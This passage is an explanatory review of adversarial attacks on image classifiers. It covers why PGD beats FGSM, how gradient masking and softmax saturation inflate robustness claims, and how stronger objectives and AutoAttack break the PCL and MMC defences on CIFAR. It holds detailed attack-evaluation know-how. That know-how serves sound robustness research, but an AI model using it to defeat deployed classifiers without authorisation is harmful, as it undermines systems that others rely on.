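$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

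An upper limit has the same form but uses the component of the gradient along the most curved direction in place of $\|g\|$. Both limits shrink as $\nu$ grows if the gradient and $c$ stay the same.

The two-pixel score is exactly quadratic, so the limits apply without approximation. The interaction term reduces the Euclidean length of the shortest successful change from 0.98 to between 0.66 and 0.84. Raising $a$ by 0.6 and lowering $b$ by 0.6 gives a score of 1.02. The curvature that makes FGSM fail at the full budget therefore also creates an adversarial example at 60% of that budget.

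The paper also tested whether reducing curvature makes a network more robust, using a method called CURE that adds a curvature penalty to the training loss instead of training on attacked images. Against a 20-step PGD attack of size 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Reducing curvature therefore seems to account for much of the benefit of adversarial training, although the penalty may also change other properties of the network.

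The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that curvature is close to zero in most directions and uses this to explain why random noise does so little damage. Random noise spreads over thousands of nearly straight directions, whereas an attack can concentrate on the few that bend sharply. This may be why noise barely disturbed Su and colleagues' collapsed clusters, while PGD moved every feature to a wrong cluster.

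### What momentum adds

On the two-pixel problem, MIM with a decay factor of 1 follows the same path as BIM. After normalisation, the second component is 0.17 in the first gradient and −0.22 in the second. Their sum is about −0.05, so MIM turns at the same point as BIM, but only by a small margin.

Old gradients can delay a necessary change of direction in MIM. If the score contained $0.25b$ instead of $0.2b$, the sum would still be positive and MIM would raise $b$ once more. Its path would be (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 0), where the score is exactly 1 and the network still gives the right answer, so MIM would need a fifth step. BIM would change direction in time and reach a score of 1.63 at its fourth step.

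Momentum helps when the gradient keeps flipping back and forth, because the flips largely cancel in the running sum while any consistent component builds up. Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations on Inception v3 were more alike in direction with momentum (MIM) than without it (BIM). They argue that this steadiness helps MIM escape small, exceptional regions where inputs fool one network but not others.

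That would explain why MIM's images transfer better to other networks. On the attacked network itself, BIM and MIM had matching success rates as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10 and as the budget grew. Recomputing the gradient therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between MIM and FGSM in the white-box setting.

### What random starts add

A multi-step attack can still end at a poor local maximum, a point from which no small allowed change raises the loss. The two-pixel example has one at (−1, 1), with a score of 0.7. Suppose PGD starts from the random point (−0.5, 0.5). Its steps of 0.25 lead to (−0.25, 0.75), (−0.5, 1), (−0.75, 1) and (−1, 1), where it stays. The attack fails, although BIM succeeded from the clean image.

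With very small steps, about 27% of random starting points lead to (−1, 1). The rest lead to (1, −1), where the score is 2.3, the highest in the box. One random start can therefore be worse than starting from the clean image. Random starts help when the attack is repeated, because two independent runs both miss this maximum only about 7% of the time, and five runs all miss it about once in 700 attempts.

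The two maxima in this example have very different scores. By contrast, when Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 points around each image, it reached maxima with similar losses and no extreme outliers, even though the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the box and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. The loss also levelled off after a small number of steps.

The loss along the straight line between two maxima dipped in the middle but remained well above its value at a random point in the box. High-loss regions were apparently so common around these images that the starting point made little difference to the final loss.

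Small differences in loss can matter for an image close to the decision boundary. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 PGD steps from one start and 91.8% under 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 90.4% with 20 starts of 40 steps each, and to 89.3% with 20 starts of 100 steps each.

Restarts had a larger effect than extra steps on a CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%, though on a subset of 1,000 test images. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) recommends restarts, which explore more of the allowed space, especially for networks trained to be robust.

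In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using just three random starts per image also raised PGD's success on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two larger datasets. The comparison between the two kinds of network tested came out the same way as before.

Not every defence produces the concentrated losses that Mądry and colleagues found. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss of a different kind of defence and found a "spiky" surface with many local minima that hinder gradient descent. Nobody appears to have repeated Mądry and colleagues' 100,000-start experiment on a class-separating network, so a single PGD run may be a less reliable test of such networks.

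### Ten steps against fifty

If the loss around class-separating networks bends strongly, extra steps should help the attacker more than they do against adversarially trained networks. Pang and colleagues ran PGD for 10 and for 50 steps on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255:

| Training | Targeted, 10 steps (%) | Targeted, 50 steps (%) | Untargeted, 10 steps (%) | Untargeted, 50 steps (%) |
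|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLDA | ≤ 1 | ≤ 1 | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| L-GM | 37.6 | 8.9 | 19.8 | 4.9 |
| MMC | 48.7 | 26.6 | 36.0 | 24.8 |
| Cross-entropy with adversarial training | 70.6 | 69.8 | 49.7 | 47.8 |
| MMC with adversarial training | 69.2 | 67.0 | 54.8 | 53.5 |

Under the targeted attack, the extra 40 steps reduce accuracy by 28.7 points for L-GM and 22.1 for MMC, but by only 0.8 for cross-entropy with adversarial training.

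The allowed range for each pixel value is 16/255 wide, so PGD can move it from one edge to the other in eight steps of 2/255. If no gradient sign changed inside the box, every pixel value would reach the best edge for the attack within eight steps, wherever PGD started, and later steps would achieve nothing. Some signs must therefore have changed for the images that L-GM and MMC classify correctly after 10 steps but misclassify after 50. The extra steps help on these images because they let the attack change direction.

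The two MMC rows share a training loss and fixed class centres, but adversarial training shrinks the fall under the targeted attack from 22.1 points to 2.2. Separated centres therefore do not by themselves force the loss to bend. Ordinary MMC training seems to do nothing to keep the loss straight between the clean image and the edge of the perturbation budget.

The adversarially trained networks in the table learned from ten-step targeted PGD, the same attack as in the first column. This arguably gave them an unfair advantage, which could explain their high score at ten steps. It would also explain why their accuracy hardly falls at fifty steps, but only if what they learned from the shorter attack also works against the longer one.

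Their stability has limits. At 16/255, twice the budget used in training, the accuracy of cross-entropy with adversarial training falls from 48.4% to 31.2% when the targeted attack goes from 10 to 50 steps. Part of this fall occurs because the range is now 32/255 wide and ten steps cover only 20/255. The loss may also be less linear at distances that training never reached.

Stable accuracy between 10 and 50 steps also doesn't establish robustness, because a targeted attack can converge quickly and still miss images that the network would misclassify under an attack with another objective. The adversarially trained cross-entropy network keeps 69.8% accuracy under 50 targeted steps but only 47.8% under 50 untargeted ones.

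Pang and colleagues report that 100 or 200 steps made little further difference on CIFAR-10. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later reduced MMC's accuracy there to below 0.5% by changing the attack's objective to target the distances to the individual class centres.

### A missing measurement

The comparison of 10 and 50 steps is indirect evidence about the shape of the loss. Direct evidence would come from measuring Hessian eigenvalues or $\gamma$ in networks trained with centre loss, L-GM, MMLDA, MMC or PCL, and in a cross-entropy network of the same architecture. No such measurement has been found.

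The closest evidence on how class separation affects the loss is a set of plots in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (2020). Bui, Le and colleagues trained an MNIST network on attacked images, with and without a term that pulls the feature of each attacked image towards that of its clean original. The loss around the image they plotted was smoother with the term. But this term compares two versions of the same image, and does not gather a class around a centre or push classes apart. They left their separate term for class separation out of this comparison. Both networks also had adversarial training, so the plots don't show how class separation alone affects the loss.

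A direct measurement would also have to allow for scale. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its curvature and $\gamma$ by ten but doesn't change the gradient signs, so the FGSM and PGD steps stay the same. Dividing $\gamma$ by the loss increase that the clean gradient predicts for FGSM removes the effect of scale. In the two-pixel example this ratio is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, so the possible error is larger than the prediction itself. A much higher ratio for PCL or MMC than for an adversarially trained network would support curvature as the explanation for PGD's success against them. A similar ratio would point to other causes, such as nearly flat gradients or an objective poorly matched to the network's answer.

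## What can make the gradients of such a model misleading?

FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD all follow the gradient, so they fail if it is zero or points the wrong way, even when an adversarial example exists within the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, following earlier work, defines a defence as causing gradient masking if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, so an attack that gets around the bad gradients can find them. The paper examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. Its new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially.

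Some defences mask gradients by design, for instance by applying an operation that has no derivative to the image. Distance-based losses don't do this, but masking can also arise by accident from rounding errors, a badly chosen attack objective or the training procedure. In published results, masking that disables only FGSM widens the gap between FGSM and PGD, while masking that disables every gradient attack raises the accuracy measured under PGD without making the model more robust.

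*Obfuscated Gradients* lists several warning signs:

- Single-step attacks beat multi-step ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients beat white-box ones.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- An unlimited budget does not bring the attack to 100% success.
- A larger budget does not help the attack.

MMC shows the second sign on CIFAR-100, where SPSA leaves less accuracy than PGD. PCL shows neither of the first two signs, because PGD beats FGSM by a wide margin and images made on a separate VGG-19 network do far less damage than white-box attacks. The paper warns that its signs may not catch every case of masking, and these two checks miss it in PCL on CIFAR-10.

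### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the true label. That gives $p_y - 1$ for the true class and $p_i$ for every other class. Backpropagation then combines these numbers into the gradient for the pixels, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write as

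$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

As the network becomes more confident, $p_y$ approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0 and the whole gradient shrinks. This is called saturation. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, so saturation causes problems for them only because of rounding.

Suppose a network with 100 classes gives the true class a logit 30 higher than each of the others. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-13}$, so $p_y$ is about $10^{-11}$ below 1. Networks usually run in single (32-bit) precision, which cannot resolve differences below about $10^{-7}$ near 1. The computer therefore rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, and the true class's part of the gradient becomes exactly zero. The other 99 parts stay nonzero, because single precision can represent very small numbers as long as they are not added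 to a large one.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measure confidence by the margin $m = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$. They find that in single precision, the true-class part of the gradient rounds to zero above a margin of about 16.6. If 99 other classes have equal logits, the true-class logit exceeds each of them by about 21 at this margin. The threshold is 36.7 in double precision but only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, where it corresponds to a true-class probability of about 99.6%.

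Losing the true-class part can reverse the attack's direction. Suppose that raising one pixel value by a unit raises the true class's logit by 3 and its only serious rival's logit by 1, and that the rival has probability $p$. The correct gradient is $p(1 - 3) = -2p$, so the attack should lower the pixel value. After rounding, only the rival's part, $+p$, remains, so the attack raises the pixel value and increases the true class's lead. The same error occurs wherever a pixel moves both logits in the same direction but moves the true class's logit faster. The sign is still correct for pixels that move the two logits in opposite directions.

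At a still larger gap, the other parts become zero too. The smallest positive number in single precision is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, according to *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), so a probability of $e^{-g}$ rounds to zero once the gap $g$ exceeds about 104. Numbers below about $10^{-38}$ have reduced precision, and some hardware and software replace them with zero, which lowers the limit to about 88. Beyond the limit, every pixel's gradient is zero and so is its sign, so FGSM and BIM return the clean image, and PGD moves only by its random start. In an experiment, *Busting the Paper Ballot* traced zero gradients at the softmax layer to this kind of limited precision in the PyTorch software library.

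Croce and Hein showed how much saturation can inflate a model's apparent robustness. They ran 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, against a published defence outside the distance-based family discussed here. Nearly every component of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided all the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, PGD found many more adversarial examples. Dividing by a positive constant does not change the order of the logits, so the network's prediction for every image stayed the same.

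Saturation mainly explains accuracy that remains after PGD, because zero gradients stop both FGSM and multi-step attacks. It cannot explain most of the gap between FGSM and BIM for PCL on CIFAR-100. BIM starts from the clean image, so it could never move if the gradient there were zero. BIM lowered PCL's accuracy 28.9 points further than FGSM did, so some part of the gradient at the clean image must have been non-zero for at least 28.9% of the test images. Partial rounding could still contribute to the gap, because FGSM would take its single full-size step in a distorted direction, while BIM might bring the margin below the threshold after a few steps and follow accurate gradients from there.

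### Objectives that avoid saturation

The simplest repair is to keep cross-entropy but compute its gradient differently. The usual code calculates $1/(1 + e^{-m})$ and then subtracts 1, which loses the small term $e^{-m}$ to rounding. Barron and colleagues instead calculate $-e^{-m}/(1 + e^{-m})$, which is mathematically equal but keeps the small term until $m$ reaches the limit of about 88. Their experiments concern training, but an attack that computes cross-entropy gradients in the usual way has the same rounding error. Double precision also helps, but it only raises the value of $m$ at which the term is lost.

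Other repairs change what the attacker maximises. The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, drops the softmax:

$$L_{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong answer, so the attacker's objective agrees with the network's decision. Its gradient at the logits is +1 for the wrong class with the largest logit and −1 for the true class, however large the gap between them. The margin still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too.

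Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR) removes this dependence by dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

$$L_{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant or adding a constant to them leaves the loss unchanged. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it approaches 0 as the second-largest logit approaches the true class's logit.

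The following example has three classes, with the true class first. The logits in the second row are those in the first row divided by 10, so the predicted class is the same in both.

| Logits | Cross-entropy gradient in single precision | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 0, −10 | 0, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −30 | −0.75 |
| 3, 0, −1 | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 | −3 | −0.75 |

The attacker can also rescale the logits and keep using cross-entropy. A loss called MIFPE divides the logits by the current gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example with 100 classes and a gap of 30, this reduces the gap to 1. The true class's probability falls to about 2.7%, and its part of the gradient becomes −0.97 instead of zero.

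The gap of 1 was chosen empirically, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive a better one in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* by minimising the rounding error relative to the gradient. If $t$ is the gap after rescaling, the part of the gradient that contrasts the runner-up with the true class is proportional to $t(1 - p_y)$. This product is small when $t$ is small, and also when $t$ is large because $1 - p_y$ approaches zero, so the best value lies in between. The product peaks at a gap of about 1.3 with two classes and about 3.6 with 99 rival classes that have equal logits. Yu and colleagues report that attacks using their version of MIFPE were stronger than those using cross-entropy, CW, DLR or the original MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

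Very small logits also cause problems, because the softmax then gives every class a similar probability and the loss may hardly change from one step to the next. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) found a CIFAR-10 network whose logits all lay close to zero. Rescaling the logits cut its accuracy under a cross-entropy attack from 52.34% to 18.29%.

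No objective is best for every network. Croce and Hein compared the three main ones on 43 networks trained to resist per-pixel attacks. With the most successful version of PGD for each objective, average accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy, 50.42% under CW and 50.47% under DLR. On individual networks, though, CW was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger.

### Do PCL networks saturate?

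PCL plausibly leads to large logits, because it rewards larger features and the logits grow with them unless the final layer's weights shrink. Doubling all the logits turns a gap of 15, where single precision still computes the whole gradient accurately, into a gap of 30, where its true-class part is computed as zero. The network's predictions and adversarial examples stay the same, but PGD with cross-entropy may no longer find those examples.

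Schwinn and colleagues measured the logits of 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks and found unusually large ones in the network by Mustafa and colleagues. They attribute precision problems in the cross-entropy to these large logits. The network's average confidence was 0.948, far above the 0.666 typical of the others. An attack using cross-entropy left it with 19.12% accuracy, while the same attack using the margin loss left it with 0.10%. Most of the accuracy that remained after the cross-entropy attack therefore depended on the attacker's choice of loss.

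These results fit saturation well, but they do not rule out other causes. Schwinn and colleagues plot the distribution of the logits without reporting how many images exceed the rounding threshold. That number cannot be inferred from an average confidence of 0.948, since the true-class gradient rounds to zero only when $p_y$ is within about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1. The margin loss also concentrates on a single rival class, so it differs from cross-entropy in more than its resistance to rounding. Dividing the logits by a constant and repeating the cross-entropy attack, as Croce and Hein did for another defence, would separate the effect of rounding from that of focusing on one rival.

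Saturation remains a hypothesis for CIFAR-100, because the measurements cover only CIFAR-10 and a hundred classes could change the size of the logits. The published PGD curve flattens at larger budgets, which hints at saturation. An attack that gains little from a much larger budget may have lost its gradient on the remaining images.

### Attacking a distance-trained network through a softmax

A network trained with MMC picks the class whose centre is nearest. An attacker who uses standard software will probably turn the distances into probabilities with a softmax and maximise the cross-entropy, although the network was not trained on that loss.

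Pang and colleagues compared this non-adaptive attack with an adaptive one that uses the MMC loss. They gave an MNIST network a two-dimensional feature layer so that they could plot its features. For two randomly chosen images, they traced the feature's path during 50 PGD steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on a plot of the ten clusters of test features. The adaptive attacks moved the features towards wrong clusters much more efficiently. The plots only illustrate this difference, because they cover two images and don't include success rates.

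The gradient of each objective with respect to the feature $f$ shows how an attack using that objective would change $f$. In this table, the logit of class $j$ is minus half the squared distance from $f$ to the class centre $c_j$.

| What the attacker maximises | Gradient at the feature | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | $\sum_{j \neq y} p_j (c_j - c_y)$ | Vanishes when the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero |
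| Half the squared distance to the true centre | $f - c_y$ | Points away from the true centre, but not towards any other |
| The same, minus half the squared distance to the nearest wrong centre | $c_j - c_y$ | Concentrates on one rival at a time |

Cross-entropy would be a reasonable choice in exact arithmetic, because its gradient points from the true centre towards those of the most likely other classes. But MMC's centres are so far apart that it can saturate. For a feature exactly on its centre, the logit gap is half the squared distance between two centres. At the usual radius of 10, the gap is about 111 with ten classes, and every part of the gradient rounds to zero. With a hundred classes it is about 101, and whether any part of the gradient stays nonzero depends on how the computer handles the smallest numbers. Features farther from their centres have smaller gaps and may still give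 the attacker a usable gradient.

The objective in the second row, which Pang and colleagues used for untargeted PGD on MMC, avoids the softmax, but its gradient vanishes at the centre, where $f - c_y$ is zero. Close to the centre, the gradient extends the feature's existing small displacement, which may not lead towards any wrong class. The gradient of the third objective always points from the true centre to a rival. This objective is also the margin loss, because half the difference between the two squared distances equals the difference between the two logits.

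A poor objective can therefore explain why a network keeps some accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, a later attack on the distances to individual centres removed almost all of MMC's remaining accuracy. A poor objective doesn't by itself explain why PGD beats FGSM, since both normally use the same one. The problem is also specific to networks that classify by distance. A PCL network classifies with an ordinary final layer, so a loss on its logits matches its decision as long as the loss doesn't saturate.

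### Training on FGSM images

Networks can also learn to make their gradients point in the wrong direction, and *Obfuscated Gradients* mentions defences that break gradient attacks this way. Training on FGSM images encourages this because the loss depends on only one altered version of each image, the one FGSM produces. The network can lower the loss by resisting every small change, or by shaping the loss surface so that FGSM's single step produces a harmless image.

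Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described a related effect, label leaking, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2017). FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixel values carries information about that label. A single step produces patterns regular enough for a network to learn to infer the label from them. Higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones is the sign of label leaking.

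*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to a sudden failure during single-step training in which accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM stays high. The CIFAR-10 network that Gomes tested has the symptoms of both effects, since it was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images and failed completely under PGD. Training on FGSM examples probably taught the network the curvature that defeated FGSM.

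This cause produces a very wide gap between FGSM and PGD and leaves little or no accuracy after PGD, so it cannot account for the 25.9% that PCL keeps. It also affects only models trained on single-step attacks. The PCL and MMC networks in the main CIFAR-100 comparisons were trained on clean images, so they had no FGSM patterns to learn. However, label leaking could partly explain the improved accuracy under FGSM of the small MNIST networks that Agarwal and colleagues retrained with FGSM images. A test with PGD would help to rule this out.

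Single-step training does not always fail in this way. Wong, Rice and Kolter added safeguards to it, and when Schwinn and colleagues attacked the resulting network, it kept 45.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under cross-entropy and 44.49% under the strongest of the four objectives.

### Changing the objective during an attack

Since each objective fails on different networks, an attacker can use more than one in the same run. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) found that alternating between objectives gave stronger attacks than any single objective on all 25 robust networks they tested, including six for CIFAR-100. Their analysis suggests that switching makes the search visit points that are farther apart. They also point to a weakness shared by cross-entropy, CW and DLR, which all combine several logits. If one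 logit's gradient is much larger than the others, it alone can determine the attack's direction.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, simplified the idea to a single switch, from cross-entropy for the initial gradient to DLR for the main run of 100 steps. Their attack builds on Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which starts with a step size of twice the budget and halves the step size when progress stalls. A refined version first takes a few stabilising steps that push the image away from the class currently ranked tenth.

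They tested the attacks on two CIFAR-100 networks at a budget of 8/255. The smaller network classifies 72.58% of clean images correctly, and the larger one 75.22%.

| Objective | Accuracy, smaller network (%) | Time, smaller network (seconds) | Accuracy, larger network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.06 | 213 | 48.12 |
| DLR | 39.59 | 216 | 43.92 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 39.00 | 215 | 43.14 |
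| The same, with stabilising steps | 38.94 | 215 | 42.88 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 43.01 | 215 | 47.19 |
| Targeted DLR against several classes | 38.81 | 1,241 | 42.70 |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR accounts for most of the improvement. On the smaller network it lowers measured accuracy by 4.5 points, and starting with cross-entropy before switching to DLR lowers it by another 0.6. The reverse order is almost as weak as using cross-entropy throughout. With the stabilising steps, the attack comes within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on both networks, in about a sixth of the time.

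Both networks were adversarially trained and neither used a class-separating loss, so the figures do not show how much switching objectives would help against PCL or MMC. They do give a rough idea of the effect on a network with real robustness, where attacks using cross-entropy overestimated accuracy by about 5 points. The overestimate was 19 points for the PCL network on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy fell almost to zero when the objective changed.

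## Does the accuracy that survives PGD hold under stronger attacks?

Mustafa and colleagues expected readers to suspect gradient masking and tested for it. On CIFAR-10, their PCL network passed three checks based on the warning signs in *Obfuscated Gradients*:

- **Multi-step attacks beat FGSM.** Accuracy was 67.7% under FGSM and 27.2% under PGD.
- **White-box attacks beat black-box ones.** Images made on a separate VGG-19 network left accuracy between 76.4% and 85.5%.
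- **Accuracy falls as the budget grows.** Under PGD it was 60.1% at a budget of 0.01, 39.3% at 0.02 and 27.2% at 0.03. They report that it reaches zero when the budget is unlimited.

They also ran an adaptive attack that maximised the sum of cross-entropy and PCL, using the learned class centres. It lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.09% under PGD and from 32.6% to 31.29% under BIM. They concluded that the defence does not obfuscate gradients.

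### How a network can pass these checks and still fail

The first two checks compare PGD with a weaker attack, so they can detect only very severe masking. Suppose that no image is robust, but PGD misses the adversarial examples for 27% of them. PGD would still easily beat FGSM, and it would also beat the transferred images, which leave at least 76.4% accuracy. The black-box check would detect the masking only if PGD failed on more than three quarters of the test set.

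The third check has a similar gap. A larger budget helps PGD on images whose gradients are usable, so average accuracy falls even if PGD makes no progress on the rest. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, describes a defence based on error-correcting codes whose designers called falling accuracy "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness. Their network still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, even though an attacker can turn every image grey at that budget. After Tramèr and colleagues removed some numerically unstable operations from the attack, changed its loss and made other improvements, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 5%.

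The PCL term in PCL's joint-loss attack does not lead efficiently to a wrong answer, although the attack looks more convincing because that term has a usable gradient even where cross-entropy saturates. In the earlier example with centres at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (−4, 0), take a feature of the first class at (1, 3). The attacker has to move it 1 unit to the right to make the second centre the nearest. The PCL gradient there is about (0.24, 0.34), so most of the movement is upwards, which never changes the nearest centre. A loss used to train a defence can therefore be a poor objective for attacking it.

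Carlini and Wagner's attack should have been a more independent test, since its logit term does not saturate like cross-entropy. If the constant $c$ that weights this term is too small, the attack can fail because it puts too much weight on keeping the change small, so attackers usually search for a suitable value for each image. Mustafa and colleagues list only an initial value of $c$. This value should hardly matter if the search is thorough, but their results depend heavily on it. On CIFAR-10, the PCL network's accuracy was 84.3% at $c = 0.001$, 63.5% at 0.01 and 41.1% at 0.1, the largest value they tried, where it was still falling steeply.

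### Ten steps of a tenth of the budget

PGD's settings were also mild, because ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ cover only half the width of the allowed range. The random start is uniform over that range, so even with a linear loss, only half the pixel values would start close enough to reach the edge where the loss is higher. The average pixel value would end up three quarters of the way from its clean value to that edge. FGSM and BIM start from the clean image and would move every value to the edge. On a curved loss, PGD also needs spare steps to change direction, and these settings provide none.

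The extended paper's larger step of $\epsilon/4$ would be enough to cross the range, but neither version reports a run of more than ten steps.

Adaptive Diversity Promoting, the ensemble defence that Mustafa and colleagues compared with PCL on CIFAR-100, shows how much these settings can matter. Its designers also used ten steps of $\epsilon/10$. Tramèr and colleagues attacked their published CIFAR-10 ensemble at a budget of 0.01, making the attack stronger in stages:

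| Change to the attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48 |
| Step size three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7 |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| That attack repeated several times | 0 |

The different attack is Brendel and Bethge's, which starts from a misclassified image far outside the perturbation budget and follows the decision boundary towards the clean image. In the first row of changes, which is the most relevant to PCL, tripling the step size without changing the loss removed almost half of the reported accuracy.

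### AutoAttack on PCL

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to choose such settings for each defence. It combines four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** runs for 100 steps. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if the loss has risen in fewer than three quarters of the recent steps, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point found so far.
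- **Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss** runs for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes, chosen because they have the highest logits on the clean image.
- **FAB**, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. AutoAttack runs it against nine target classes too.
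- **Square Attack** makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It uses the network's output scores but no gradients, and AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

The targeted DLR loss for a target class $t$ is

$$L = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. With the untargeted loss's denominator, $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class and the image was still correctly classified. Including the fourth logit avoids this.

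Croce and Hein tested PCL, MMC and many other defences on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives accuracies in per cent at a budget of 8/255, with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Test | PCL | MMC | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.16 | 93.52 | 87.14 |
| Accuracy claimed under attack | 32.32 | 31.4 | 47.04 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 8.16 | 89.48 | 44.75 |
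| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 1.13 | 0.00 | 44.28 |
| FAB | 0.71 | 0.00 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 33.91 | 35.82 | 53.10 |
| All four combined | 0.28 | 0.00 | 44.04 |

The PCL network still classifies 28 of the 10,000 images correctly, not the 3,232 that the claimed figure implies.

It is unclear which training run produced the PCL checkpoint. Croce and Hein used original models where they could get them and otherwise retrained the defence with its designers' code. The checkpoint's 89.16% clean accuracy and claimed 32.32% robust accuracy match none of the CIFAR-10 networks in the PCL paper, whose clean accuracies range from 90.45% to 91.89%. The result is strong evidence against the method, but not a direct re-test of the network that scored 27.2%. Schwinn and colleagues got a similar result with a margin loss, which reduced a PCL network's accuracy to 0.10%.

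The individual results also help explain the overestimate. Auto-PGD with ordinary cross-entropy reduces accuracy to 8.16%. If the claimed figure came from a cross-entropy attack, as most of the paper's results did, a better search accounts for about 24 of the 32 missing points. The other attacks remove most of the rest. Saturation may also have contributed to those 24 points, because Auto-PGD's initial step of twice the budget can move an image out of a region with zero gradients, while steps of a tenth of the budget may leave it there.

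Square Attack's result casts doubt on the black-box check. Without using gradients, the attack reduces accuracy to 33.91%, almost the same as the claimed white-box result of 32.32%. The transferred images in the PCL paper left accuracy more than twice as high. They were a weak black-box attack, so the fact that PGD lowered accuracy further is little evidence of PGD's strength.

By contrast, the adversarially trained network's three gradient-based results are within half a point of one another, and the combined attack lowers its claimed accuracy by only three points, so AutoAttack does not break every model it is run against. It lowered the claimed accuracy of 48 of the 49 deterministic models in the study, but by more than 30 points for only eight, including PCL and MMC.

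AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. One defence with a discontinuous activation function kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a longer run of Square Attack left it with 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists the best known robust accuracy alongside AutoAttack's result for more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

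### SPSA on MMC

Pang and colleagues had better evidence for MMC than a transfer test. They attacked the network itself with SPSA, which compares the loss at pairs of nearby images. For a random direction $v$, in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount $h$, the slope along $v$ is roughly

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h}$$

Multiplying this slope by $v$ gives a very noisy estimate of the whole gradient, and averaging over many random directions reduces the noise.

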